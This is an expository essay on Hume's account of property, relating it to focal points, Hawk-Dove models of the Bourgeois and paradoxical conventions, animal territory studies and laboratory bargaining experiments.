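Hume's examples are meant to show how the imagination assigns property when usefulness doesn't settle who should have it. If a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelled over a bottle of Rhenish, a bottle of Burgundy and a bottle of port, an umpire who wanted to look impartial would give each man the wine of his own country. A hunter who has chased a hare to exhaustion thinks it unjust if someone else rushes in and seizes it, but a man reaching for an apple has no complaint if someone quicker picks it. Both men had the thing within their power, but Hume argues that because hares do not naturally keep still, the hare's stillness is the hunter's work and connects it with him.

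Hume also thinks his theory is supported by prescription, the rule that long possession gives ownership. The passing of fifty years can change who owns a field without changing anything in the field itself, so ownership must depend on how people feel about the field and its possessor.

Rules that rest on the imagination sometimes fail to settle who owns something. Hume retells a story about two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner threw his spear into the gates before the other could reach them. Hume says nobody can decide which colony owned the city, because two relations compete and the imagination has no exact standard for comparing them. How much someone acquires can be just as uncertain. A man who lands on a small desert island acquires all of it, but on an island as large as Great Britain he acquires only what he immediately possesses.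 Merely seeing something hidden or obscure may be enough to acquire it, and Hume cites the maxim that a whole continent belongs to the nation that first discovered it.

### From what seems natural to what people expect

A person who finds it natural that possessors keep things still has no reason to yield unless he expects the possessor to stand firm. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how such an expectation can arise in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, which Isoni, Sugden and Zheng retell in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020), two army commanders each want to halt their advance without a battle. If a river or a ridge lies between them, it is the obvious place to stop, and they can settle on it without communicating. The line may leave one army with more or better land, but the other army still stops there because each commander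 expects the other to treat that line, and no other, as the boundary.

Schelling called such a solution a focal point. People converge on it without communicating because it stands out to each of them and each expects it to stand out to the others. Hume's three travellers could divide the wine this way without an umpire. Each would take the wine of his own country if he expected the other two to notice the same match between wines and nationalities. Hume's theory of association explains which solution will stand out. Schelling's theory adds a reason for people to accept that solution even when they would have preferred another.

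Sugden (2005), in the chapter *Possession*, uses the division of the North Sea as an example. After the discovery of oil and gas under the seabed, several states had possible claims and most of them could harm most of the others, so they needed a division that all would accept. To divide the seabed equally, they would first have had to agree on which countries counted and whether to measure the shares by area or by oil. The Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf (1958) had laid down a different rule. Unless neighbouring states agreed otherwise or special circumstances applied, the boundary ran along the line equally distant from their coasts, so each state got the seabed nearest to it. No state had possessed the seabed or done anything to earn it, but nearness linked each part to one state, and every government could see which. In Sugden's view, possession likewise settles disputes between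 individuals because it is a prominent relation between a person and a thing.

Prominence explains why people settle disputes by possession rather than by the length of their thumbs, but not why the possessor wins, since "yield to the possessor" and "yield to the intruder" both depend on the same visible difference. Hume's argument from resemblance is one answer. A simpler one, which doesn't show up in a model with only two contestants, is that a thing usually has one possessor, while everybody else is a potential intruder. If three people want a field that one of them occupies, "the possessor keeps it" picks out a single person, but "the intruder gets it" leaves the other two to fight over it. Hume argues similarly that if people ignored first possession, they would have no reason to assign the thing to any later possessor.

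### How strong are focal points?

People find focal points easily when they don't mind which solution they reach. Schelling's evidence for this came from informal experiments with very simple games. In *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested whether shared ideas of what stands out help people choose alike in games whose solutions differ only in their labels. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng report that experimenters have widely replicated and extended Schelling's results since 1994.

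In a dispute over property, however, each side would prefer to win. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how much such a conflict matters. Two players each chose between options called X and Y, without communicating, and earned money only if they chose the same one. In the first version both earned $5 whichever option they agreed on. In the others, one player earned slightly or considerably more if they agreed on X, and the other earned more if they agreed on Y. Isoni and colleagues give these results, where the last column is the chance that two players drawn at random would have matched:

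| What the two players earn if they match | Players who chose X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

Tossing coins would have produced a match half the time, so a difference of ten cents was enough to make people do worse than chance. With that difference, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than the others did. If equal numbers played each role, only about a quarter of those whom X favoured must have chosen it, compared with about three quarters of the rest. Each side seems to have given way because it expected the other to hold out for the extra ten cents. With $6 or $10 at stake, most players on both sides held out for the larger payoff. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found broadly the same pattern when they divided the payoffs by ten and when they tripled them.

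This seems to count against Sugden's account, because the conflict over property is much sharper. In the running example, the winner gets 40 and the loser nothing. But the labels X and Y had no connection with either player, whereas possession connects one of them with the thing in dispute. Cues that single out a player seem to be stronger. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which one player earned 600 points and the other 200 if they chose the same option, and neither earned anything if they did not. When the two chose at the same time, 19 per cent of pairs reached the outcome that favoured the first player. When the first player chose earlier, but the second could not see the choice, the figure rose to 62 per cent. Going first gave that player no power and the other no information, but it apparently led both to expect that the first player would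 get the larger share. This fits Hume's remark that the first possession always engages the attention most.

A cue also has to distinguish the two people in dispute. In a Swedish experiment by Holm (2000), both men and women more often held out for the larger payoff when they knew they were playing against a woman. This helped a man and a woman to coordinate, but two women who both held out earned nothing. Possession distinguishes people more reliably, because two people can rarely both have sole possession of the thing they dispute.

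A 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden comes closer to a dispute over goods. Two players each received four random cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and no other combination was worth anything. Unless one player held all four aces, each player named a sum, and both got what they asked for if their demands totalled no more than £10. Since the aces were dealt by luck and were worth something only together, a player with three had no obvious reason to expect more than a player with one. Of the players with two aces, 95 per cent asked for £5. Of those with one, only 48 per cent did, and 33 per cent asked for £2.50. Players with three aces were more cautious than they needed to be: 52 per cent asked for £5, 24 per cent for £6 and only 12 per cent for £7.50. The number of aces players held therefore affected what they claimed, although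 many still asked for an equal share.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, let players claim objects from a common stock instead of choosing between ready-made divisions. The experimenters added cues that connected particular objects with particular players without changing the objects' value. These cues worked as powerful focal points. Players wasted less money, even in games with no division that was both equal and efficient, and the players favoured by the cues regularly earned more. The framing of the task therefore seems to matter a good deal, and claiming objects is much more like a property dispute than choosing between X and Y is.

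The evidence since then is less favourable. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) told players only their own payoffs, hoping they would focus less on the conflict. Players used the information anyway, although it could not help them coordinate, and the cues improved their success only slightly. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025), players claimed near discs more often than far ones, but some players favoured by the layout did not use their advantage.

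Prominence alone is thus too weak to reliably settle a serious dispute between two people who meet once. But if people meet many times and learn, weak prominence may be enough, because even a slight tendency for possessors to stand firm reinforces itself.

### A small advantage to start with

Possessors may also stand firm because they have slightly more to gain or are slightly more likely to win. Maynard Smith and Parker left out such differences to show that convention could settle a contest without them. When the differences are included, even small ones are enough to select one of the two conventions.

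If the members of a population initially fight two times in three regardless of possession, and the disputed thing is worth 44 to its possessor and 40 to the intruder, possessors average 9.3 from fighting and 7.3 from yielding. Possessors therefore begin to fight more often. Intruders at first do equally well either way, but once possessors fight more, intruders do better to yield. The population moves to the Bourgeois rule even though winning is worth only a tenth more to possessors.

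Strength has a similar effect. Suppose possessors are the stronger side and *x*, the chance that the stronger side wins a fight, is 0.55. In the same starting population, a possessor averages 10 by fighting and 6.7 by yielding, while an intruder averages 3.3 by fighting and 6.7 by yielding. Both sides therefore move towards the Bourgeois rule at once.

Hume's explanation of present possession implies an advantage of this kind. If people become fond of what they have long used and hardly miss what they have never had, possessors value the disputed things more than intruders do. Hume uses this to explain why everyone would accept the existing distribution, but it also gives possessors a reason to fight harder.

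An advantage this small decides the outcome only where people have no rule yet. In a population that already follows the paradoxical rule, intruders always fight. A possessor who resisted would average −8 with the difference in value and −5 with the difference in strength, so he does better to give way and get 0. The rule disappears only if possessors gain on average by resisting. With equal values, that requires *x*V to exceed (1 − *x*)C, so *x* must be greater than C/(V + C), which is 0.6 in this example.

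If possessors have such large advantages that they would stand firm under any rule, respect for possession is no longer a convention, because no other regularity could have served in its place. Possessors fight because they gain by fighting, and intruders yield because they would probably lose. The explanation from real advantages therefore supports Hume only if the advantages are smaller than this, but still large enough to make the Bourgeois rule more likely than its opposite.

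### When the loser comes back

A single Hawk-Dove contest ends when one side has the prize. If the prize is a territory or a tool, the winner becomes its possessor, and the loser may return as an intruder. Under the paradoxical rule, the loser then takes the prize back, the new loser returns to do the same, and so on. Biologists call this "infinite regress", and some of them long thought it explained why the paradoxical rule is so rare in nature.

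Let *w* be the chance that the same two animals meet again after each contest. On average they meet 1/(1 − *w*) times, which is ten times if *w* is 0.9. If both are Bourgeois, the same animal would keep the territory throughout. Two paradoxical animals would exchange it ten times, and if moving in and moving out both take effort, these exchanges would waste a lot of effort.

But a rule can be wasteful and still be stable. In a population that follows the paradoxical rule, an owner that resists avoids the effort of moving out but has to fight an intruder that is certain to fight back. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt modelled the argument formally and found that infinite regress does not always eliminate the paradoxical rule. Bourgeois is the only stable convention if both *w* and the cost of fighting exceed certain thresholds, which depend on the costs of taking over a possession and giving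 one up. Later work on the model also allowed mixed populations and found that animals may respect possession some of the time, and that how often they do so depends on *w* and the cost of fighting.

The regress matters more for Hume than for biologists who want to explain why animals rarely fight, because he wanted a rule that would make possession stable. The paradoxical rule prevents fights but leaves possession as unstable as having no rule. A farmer who had to give his harvest to the next person who asked would have little reason to sow. When Hume says that people could have had other rules of property, he means other ways of deciding who the owner is, such as inheritance by the youngest child instead of the eldest. A rule that nobody keeps anything would not make possession stable. People therefore have a good reason to prefer the Bourgeois rule, but this doesn't show that a population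 already following the paradoxical rule could switch to it.

### Agents that choose whom to visit

In all the models so far, contestants meet at random. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018), simulated agents instead learn where to go as well as how to behave, and they usually settle on the paradoxical rule.

In each round, every agent visits one other agent, and the two play a Hawk-Dove game. The host stands for the possessor and the visitor for the intruder. A Hawk gets 1 against a Dove and 0 against another Hawk. In one of the paper's illustrations, a Dove gets 0.6 against another Dove and 0.2 against a Hawk. These four payoffs equal those of the running example after adding 10 to each and dividing by 50.

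Agents learn by reinforcement. Each agent keeps a weight for every option, chooses each option with a probability proportional to its weight, and adds the payoff to the weight of the option it chose. It reduces old weights by 1 per cent each time, and occasionally chooses at random by mistake. It keeps separate weights for hosting and visiting, so it can learn to behave differently at home and away.

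In a population of twenty where all weights start at 1, a visitor that fights and receives a payoff of 1 raises its weight for fighting away from home to 1.99, while its weight for yielding falls to 0.99. If nothing else changes, it will fight on about two of its next three visits. Its chance of choosing the same host next time also rises, from about 5 per cent to about 10. The host learns only how to behave as a host, since it cannot control who visits it.

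Foley and colleagues first ran the model with agents visiting each other at random. With equal payoffs for the two roles, the populations divided evenly between the Bourgeois and paradoxical rules, as the theory predicts. When agents could learn whom to visit, the paradoxical rule became by far the most common outcome. They tried almost the whole range of Hawk-Dove payoffs, ran each simulation for a million rounds, and found the same general behaviour in populations from 20 to 2,000 agents.

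The paradoxical rule can emerge because visitors seek out hosts who give way. If a host happens to yield a few times early on, visitors who fight there do well, so they return and become more likely to fight whenever they visit. The host now meets many aggressive visitors and gets 0.2 from each by yielding but nothing by fighting back, so it learns to yield at home. It becomes a hub in a network, with many visitors who rarely go anywhere else. Eventually two such hubs discover each other, usually because one of them makes a random choice, and each learns that it can fight successfully at the other's home. They now follow the whole paradoxical rule, yielding as hosts and fighting as visitors, and the rest of the population soon learns it too. If agents never choose at random, the population usually remains a mixture of hubs and aggressive visitors.

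A host that fights has no comparable influence. Visitors get little or nothing from it and go elsewhere, so few of them encounter its example.

Skyrms had argued that learners who respond to small inequalities in value or strength would strongly favour the Bourgeois rule. Foley and colleagues found that when agents choose their hosts, the paradoxical rule remained common even if the payoffs favoured Bourgeois, and Bourgeois prevailed regularly only if the payoffs favoured it very strongly. They conclude that animals and people probably respect ownership mainly because territories and resources are valuable to hold, rather than because of convention. This contradicts the usual account from Maynard Smith onwards, in which respect for possession is one of two equally good ways to avoid a fight. It also contradicts Hume, as far as he relies on the imagination to choose between the two ways.

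Whether it does depends on how closely a host resembles a possessor, and the resemblance is poor. An agent in the model gains as a host only when a visitor comes, so a host that drives everyone away gets no benefit from being left in peace and cannot learn that deterrence works. A real possessor stands firm in order to be left in peace, because he goes on eating from his orchard whether or not anyone challenges him.

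The other difference is that a host who gives way remains a host. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, losers either keep their territories or can easily find others, and that the result might change if territories were scarce and necessary for survival. They suggest the model may explain customs of hospitality, in which hosts defer to their guests. A host who offers a visitor the best chair still has it when the visitor goes home. Hume was concerned with goods that the visitor can take away. If the owner lets him take them, the two exchange roles and the regress begins.

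## Do animals and people behave as the theory says?

The best-known field study of respect for possession began by accident in the summer of 1976, when the zoologist Nick Davies noticed butterflies circling each other in patches of sunlight in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, where he was living. He had just finished a doctorate on wagtails and had not read Maynard Smith and Parker's paper, which came out that year. When Sridhar interviewed him forty years later for *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018), Davies no longer accepted the interpretation that had made his study famous.

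### Butterflies that yield to the resident

Male speckled wood butterflies perch in sunlit patches on the forest floor and wait for females. When another male flies down from the canopy, the two spiral upwards together for a few seconds. The visitor then leaves and the owner returns to his perch. Davies marked several hundred butterflies with felt-tip pens and carried out three experiments.

He began by removing owners. Each time, a male from the canopy settled in the vacant patch and started to defend it, so the visitors wanted the territories and the owners had been keeping them out.

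Davies then waited for a newcomer to settle before he released the original owner. He expected the original owner to win easily, but the newcomer won every time, even if he had held the patch for only a minute or two and the original owner had held it for hours. Differences in strength did not seem to explain this, because if owners won by being stronger, the original owner should have got his patch back. The same male won as an owner and lost as an intruder, as the Bourgeois strategy requires.

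In the last experiment, Davies tried to slip a second male into an occupied patch without the owner noticing. He managed it only about five times, because owners usually spotted the intruder at once. When the two males eventually met, they fought far harder than usual. The theory predicts this, since each male took itself for the owner. Davies never recorded who won, because he was so thrilled by the fights that he let the butterflies fly out of sight.

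### Warmth, motivation and fighting ability

Time in the net may have put the original owners at a disadvantage. Davies released some of them onto empty patches, and they quickly took up their territories again, but this doesn't show that they could still beat a rival. Other biologists suggested that the warmer male wins, since an owner warms up in the sun and a captive cools down in a net. Davies doubts this because the canopy was sunny too. That is a good answer for ordinary contests, in which the visitor came from the canopy, but not for the reversal, in which the loser came from a net. He adds that later studies have also cast doubt on the temperature explanation.

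In Sweden, by contrast, Wickman and Wiklund filmed male speckled woods fighting aggressively over sunspots (*Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, 1983). Encounters averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and then became shorter. *Do ownership conventions really exist?*, a University of Maryland lecture slide, states that Swedish owners that returned after a removal fought long battles and usually won, the opposite of what happened at Wytham. Either the Swedish territories were worth more, or removal affected the males' fighting ability differently.

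The most direct challenge came in 2004 from Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*. After controlled experiments on the same species, they concluded that butterflies do not use residency as an arbitrary cue, as people might use a coin toss. Their results suggested that the more aggressive males accumulate as residents. Later experiments suggested that motivation also matters, since time in a sunspot made a male persist longer in a fight and so win more often, even if he had started as the weaker of the two. A companion page to an Oxford University Press textbook now describes the claim that residents always win as rejected.

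Davies himself says he adopted the idea of an arbitrary convention too quickly. He thinks ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability. He also thinks the intruders he studied retreated quickly because sunspots weren't worth a serious fight. Sunspots became vacant so often that most males from the canopy eventually got one.

But plentiful sunspots explain only why neither male fights hard, not why the intruder is the one to leave. Grafen allowed that a convention might settle that when the stakes are so low. The Wytham experiments are therefore still compatible with a convention, but they cannot establish one as long as the cooling of the captives could also explain the results.

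In birds, the length of possession affects who wins a territory. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit*, removed resident pairs, let replacements move in, and then released the residents. The two pairs fought longer and more physically than neighbours or ordinary intruders do, and the replacements were more likely to win the longer they had been there. Time would not matter in this way if the birds followed a rule of yielding to whoever is in possession. Davies suggests that a bird fights harder for a territory it has got to know. A butterfly can't get to know its patch of sun in this way, because the patch moves across the forest floor all day.

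Confusion about ownership seems to lead to serious fights in many species, as it did in Davies's last experiment. Kemp (2003), in *Twilight fighting in the evening brown butterfly*, describes this as a consistent finding in butterflies, although most of the research suggests that the better fighter wins. We would expect such fights if residents and intruders follow different rules, but they could also arise if holding a territory makes an animal a better or more determined fighter.

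### The species that do the opposite

If possession were only a convenient label, residents of some species should give way to intruders. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, reviewed the literature on animal contests and knew of only two species in which intruders attack and residents systematically retreat. One is the goldeye, a fish that biologists observed doing this in captivity. The other is *Oecobius civitas*, a social spider and the standard example of the paradoxical rule. In the usual account, a spider that has lost its shelter enters another spider's, and the occupant leaves without a fight and has to find a new one.

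The evidence for the spider is weak. It goes back to a 1976 *Scientific American* article by Burgess, and Kokko and colleagues cite a later discussion that takes a different view. A resident that leaves may not value its shelter enough to fight for it. To show that the spiders follow the paradoxical rule, an observer would need to see the same spider insist on taking a shelter as an intruder and give way as a resident, as Davies saw individual butterflies change their behaviour with their role. The observer would also need to show that shelters are worth fighting over.

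*Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) reports, citing the review by Kokko and colleagues, that 84 species follow the Bourgeois rule and only one follows its opposite. The imbalance is striking even if two species follow the opposite rule. But the count doesn't show that the 84 species follow a convention, because owners could also win this often by being stronger or having more to lose.

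### When behaviour determines the stakes

Kokko and colleagues wanted to explain the imbalance without assuming that owners have any advantage. They took up Grafen's objection that V and C depend on how the population behaves, and built a model in which neither is fixed in advance.

The population consists of territory owners and floaters, which are animals without a territory. Only owners breed, and each produces one offspring per unit of time. The young start as floaters. A floater can take over a territory when its owner dies, or it can challenge a living owner. A strategy sets the probability that an animal defends its territory as an owner and the probability that it challenges an owner as a floater. If the owner and the floater both fight, each wins half the time, and the loser may die.

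Suppose that owners always defend, and that owners and floaters both die from causes other than fighting at a rate *m*. Each floater inspects *r* occupied territories per unit of time and challenges the owner with probability *y*, and a fight kills the loser with probability *k*. If there are *n* floaters for every territory, fights cause *nryk* deaths per territory, and other causes account for *m* owners and *nm* floaters. In a stable population these deaths must add up to the one birth per territory, so

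*n* = (1 − *m*)/(*m* + *ryk*).

More fighting means fewer floaters. The vacancies left by owners that die naturally are then shared among fewer competitors, and each floater finds one at a rate of *m*/*n*. In one of the cases that Kokko and colleagues plot, *m* is 0.5, *r* is 10 and *k* is 0.5. Their equations then give these chances that a floater will get a territory before it dies:

| How often other floaters challenge | Floaters per territory | Chance if it only waits | Chance if it always challenges |
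|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 50% | 65% |
| One encounter in ten | 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| Always | 0.09 | 92% | 78% |

If no floater ever challenges an owner, a floater that starts to challenge has a better chance than the rest of getting a territory, so full respect for ownership breaks down. This is Grafen's desperado effect. But if every floater challenges, fighting kills so many that only one floater is left for every eleven territories, and a floater does better to wait for a vacancy. The population settles where challenging and waiting do equally well, with floaters challenging in about one encounter in ten. Kokko and colleagues call this partial respect.

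Respect for ownership depends heavily on how dangerous fighting is. If only one loser in ten dies, instead of one in two, a floater that challenges has an 87 per cent chance of getting a territory even when all the others challenge too, compared with 75 per cent if it waits. The population then never develops any respect for ownership.

More fighting makes floaters cautious but makes owners defend their territories more firmly, even though the two are equally strong and a territory produces offspring at the same rate whoever holds it. When floaters die in fights, fewer are left to challenge the surviving owners, so a territory becomes more valuable to hold.

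The model has four possible stable outcomes:

- **Complete respect:** owners defend and floaters never challenge. This requires dangerous fights and a high natural death rate among owners, so that vacancies arise often.
- **Partial respect:** owners defend and floaters sometimes challenge. Challenges become rarer as fighting becomes more dangerous, as owners die more often from other causes, and as floaters come across territories more quickly.
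- **No respect:** everybody fights. This is likely when fights are fairly safe, owners live long, and floaters die young and rarely come across a territory.
- **The paradoxical rule:** owners leave and intruders take over. This requires that owners die often and floaters rarely, that floaters come across many territories, and that fights are dangerous, so an owner loses little by stepping down.

To see which outcome is most likely, Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of death rates, inspection rates and fighting risks, and started each population with everyone always fighting. The population evolved complete or partial respect in 592 cases, kept fighting in 398, and evolved the paradoxical rule in only 10. In those 10, owners died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters, which would be very unusual in nature.

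These figures are not estimates of how common each rule should be among real species, because real death rates aren't spread evenly between zero and one. The result also depends on where a population starts, since the paradoxical rule is stable wherever either form of respect is, and a population that began near it could stay there. The model explains only why a population of fighters would rarely move towards it. Foley and colleagues found the reverse, but their hosts keep their place when they give way, whereas an owner in this model loses it.

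Kokko and colleagues also ran a version in which some animals are born stronger than others. They assumed that an animal knows whether it is an owner or a floater but not how strong it is. In one example, half the animals are born strong and the stronger side always wins, so *x* = 1. Floaters then challenged in 23 per cent of encounters, compared with about 40 per cent when strength made no difference. By then 94 per cent of owners were strong, but only 48 per cent of floaters were, so being an owner had become a sign of strength. Across the cases they tried, however, differences in strength had only a modest effect. They conclude that these differences reinforce respect for ownership but are not needed to produce it. This conclusion applies to animals that can't tell when they are stronger than their opponent, since a strong floater that recognised a weak owner would have much less reason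 to hold back.

### What observers record

The theory is about who chooses to start a fight, but most field biologists record who wins. Kokko and colleagues argue that this makes much of the evidence hard to interpret. They think Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies may not respect ownership, because every contest began immediately. Even then, owners would win most contests if the stronger males had already taken the territories.

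Observers can also underestimate respect for ownership. Turner's 1994 study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish focused on fighting tactics and left out encounters in which the intruder simply retreated, which made up 95 per cent of the total. Anyone who looked only at the remaining 5 per cent would miss nearly all the cases in which possession might have decided the outcome.

But not every retreat is a sign of respect for ownership, since some visitors may not have come for the territory. Grafen points out that an intruder that would always yield to an owner has no reason to approach one. He suggests that speckled woods fly down only to see whether a patch is free, and would not come if they could tell from further away. If so, the spiral flight is not really a contest. Under a fully effective Bourgeois rule, real fights happen only by mistake, so the rule can't explain who wins them.

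Mistakes about ownership might even help the Bourgeois rule survive. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues found that the rule is stable under a wider range of conditions if intruders sometimes believe they are owners, as may happen when the real owner is away for a while. They do not think this fully explains why the paradoxical rule is so rare.

Kokko and colleagues find that prior residence has the strongest effects when the contestants are about the same size, when better fighters tend to become residents, or when residence itself gives an advantage, as a burrow does to the animal inside it. We would expect the first result if animals followed a convention, because possession should matter most when the contestants are otherwise evenly matched. In the other two situations, residents would tend to win even without a convention.

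### People in a Hawk-Dove game

Observing how people treat possession without law is even harder, since nearly every society punishes theft. Fabbri and colleagues therefore brought 474 people, mostly students, into a laboratory in Rome to play a Hawk-Dove game for money. They wanted to know whether players would use possession to coordinate, whether some groups would settle on the paradoxical rule, and whether it mattered how a player had come to possess the prize.

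The participants played 30 rounds in groups of six. In each round, the computer paired them anonymously and at random within their group, and each pair competed for 50 tokens, worth €1. If both chose Hawk, they lost 25 tokens each. A Hawk paired with a Dove took all 50, and two Doves got 15 each, because the experimenters made sharing slightly wasteful. In the terms used here, V was 50 and C was 100. Nobody was stronger than anyone else, and the instructions never used words such as "owner" or "property". After every round, players learnt their opponent's choice and how often their group had been choosing Hawk.

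Each version set the two players in a pair apart in a different way. In three versions, one player held the 50 tokens before the contest began. In *Gift*, the computer picked that player at random. In *Labor*, the tokens went to whoever positioned more sliders correctly on a screen in one minute. In *Treasure Trove*, both players searched the same 25 squares for a hidden code, and the first to find and register it got the tokens. In the other two versions, neither player held the tokens beforehand, and the players differed only in colour. *Lucky Red* assigned the colours at random, and *Master Red* assigned them by the result of the same treasure hunt.

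The approximate percentages below come from the regression estimates for a typical player, without adjusting for personal characteristics. In the colour versions, "possessor" means the winner of the treasure hunt (*Master Red*) or the colour that more often took the tokens from a yielding opponent in the first ten rounds (*Lucky Red*).

| Version | Basis of the difference | Advantage | Possessors who fought | Intruders who fought |
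|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Effort | Tokens | 73% | 32% |
| Treasure Trove | Search | Tokens | 67% | 42% |
| Master Red | Search | Colour only | 61% | 31% |
| Gift | Chance | Tokens | 57% | 36% |
| Lucky Red | Chance | Colour only | 54% | 52% |

When one player had possession, the players coordinated on the Bourgeois rule and never on its opposite, the paradoxical rule. In some individual rounds, though, a possessor gave way and an intruder took the tokens. If players had been indifferent between the two rules, about half the groups should have ended up with the paradoxical one. Players coordinated best in the three versions in which a player had earned the tokens or the colour. In *Lucky Red*, only one group developed a clear pattern, and players otherwise behaved much as if they could not see the colours.

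These results support the theory, but people followed the rule much less consistently than the theory's ideal players would. Even in *Labor*, about a quarter of possessors gave way and almost a third of intruders fought. In *Gift*, possessors fought about 57 per cent of the time. An intruder gains equally from fighting and yielding when the possessor fights seven times in twelve (58 per cent), so intruders in *Gift* had almost no financial reason to yield, yet only about a third of them fought. Fear of losing money cannot fully explain why so few did, because intruders in *Lucky Red* faced the same possible losses and fought about half the time.

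The participants had grown up with property, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that these students may have learnt outside the laboratory to associate possession with a claim. They also cite research in which young children defend what they have and recognise other people's possessions, and they take this as a sign that the disposition is partly innate. But the children may have learnt it too, since they have been told for years to give things back. The experiment shows that people who know about property will apply it to a game that never mentions it, but leaves open whether people with no such experience would invent it.

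It also gave players only two choices and kept the cost of a fight at twice the value of the prize. In other experiments, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had people forage in a virtual territory, and Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) studied whether groups whose members could steal from one another would develop property. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, designed a Hawk-Dove experiment that varies how harsh the conflict is. This matters because the Bourgeois rule is stable only while C exceeds V.

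### Convention, advantage or desert

A colour assigned by chance did not work as well as possession within 30 rounds, though it should have if possession mattered only as a convenient label. Players might have learnt to use the colours eventually, since conventions based on arbitrary traits also took a long time to form in Herrmann and Skyrms's simulations. But they used possession from early on and always in the same direction, which suggests that they already had an expectation about possessors when they started.

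Possessors in the experiment had no material advantage, since the tokens were worth the same to both players and a fight cost both the same, but they could still have had a psychological one. The economist Herbert Gintis argued in 2007 that people mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it, so a possessor will fight harder than an intruder. If this were the main reason for the Bourgeois pattern, people who received tokens by chance should have fought much more often than people who received only a colour by chance. They fought in an estimated 57 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for those who received a colour. Intruders changed more, fighting in about 36 per cent of cases when the other player held the tokens and 52 per cent when the players had only colours. Unearned possession therefore seems to have worked mainly by making the other player hold back.

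Possessors fought considerably more often in *Labor*, where they had earned the tokens, than in *Gift*, where they had received them by luck, but intruders yielded at about the same rate in both. Effort apparently made possessors more willing to insist on their claim without making intruders more willing to recognise it. Fabbri and colleagues read the result as support for Locke's view of labour, and it is certainly evidence that people feel entitled to what they have worked for. But intruders who accepted Locke's argument should have yielded more readily in *Labor*, and there is little sign that they did.

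*Master Red* is the best evidence that desert matters apart from possession. The winners of the treasure hunt held only a colour and no tokens, yet their groups coordinated about as well as groups whose winners held the tokens, and better than the groups in *Gift*. Hume's objection to merit, that everyone judges it in his own favour, didn't arise in the laboratory because a computer determined who had won. When two people disagree about who did the work or whose work counts, they can fight about merit too, and possession is usually easier to see.

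The animal evidence suggests that owners win more because of real advantages than by convention. Great tits win more often the longer they have held a territory, and the butterfly research after Davies points mostly to fighting ability and persistence. Kokko and colleagues show that a population could come to respect ownership without such advantages, but not that any particular species did. In people, by contrast, Fabbri and colleagues found respect for possession even without differences in strength. They removed those differences by design, so their experiment doesn't show how a stronger player would have behaved.

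Experiments in which people can take money from others come closer to that question. In a dictator game with taking, one participant decides how much to take from another, who can do nothing about it, so C is zero. The Hawk-Dove theory therefore predicts that the taker will take everything. Yet Fabbri and colleagues report ample evidence that takers respect the other person's property to some extent.

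Their restraint can't come from fear of the owner, but it may well depend on their society. Fabbri et al. (2024) study taking from strangers in Benin after a reform of property rights. They also describe a 2017 experiment there, in which formal property rights had reduced how much villagers took from others in their own village, even though the owners in the game still couldn't resist. This fits Hodgson's view that legal recognition changes how people treat possessions, and also Hume's view that upbringing and approval restrain people when their immediate interest does not. Both explanations assume that the taker belongs to a community that has taught him what counts as someone else's.

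## Does the rule bind a newcomer who had no part in forming it?

Participants in the experiments in Rome and Benin had learnt about property from the people around them, whereas a newcomer has not, and he had no say in the local rule. Real newcomers are often stronger or weaker than the people they join, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of being new. So we can imagine a newcomer who is exactly as strong as everyone else and arrives in a population that already defers to possessors. The disputed thing is still worth 40, and the loser of a fight still loses 60.

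A newcomer does better to yield when he is the intruder and to stand firm when he is the possessor. Someone who was there when the rule began faces the same payoffs, so both have the same reason to follow it. That reason doesn't depend on when a person arrived or on anything he once agreed to.

### Consent and origin

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume reaches the same conclusion about government, and he adds that respect for property rests on the same foundation. His opponents held that people owe obedience because they or their ancestors promised it. Hume accepts that the earliest societies began with some kind of agreement, but he thinks it can have no authority now because it is so old and governments have changed so many times since. If it still had authority, it would also have to bind the remote descendants of the people who made it, which republican writers themselves would never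 allow.

Hume also denies that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language can't choose to leave. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and who doesn't accept the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea. The nearest thing to real consent is a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws, yet people rely on his allegiance less than on that of a native who never chose to live there. This is awkward for the consent theory. It is also slightly awkward for a Humean, because conventions depend on expectations. If the locals doubt a stranger, they may refuse to recognise his possessions as his, and then he gains less from the rule than they do.

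Hume himself says that people restrain themselves because experience teaches them that society would otherwise collapse. This reason depends on present circumstances and would be just as good if the rule had begun in a crime. Hume thinks it often did. He says that the ownership of any land or house, if traced back far enough, will at some point rest on fraud and injustice. If a rule needed an honest origin to be binding, nobody would have to respect anyone's ownership of land.

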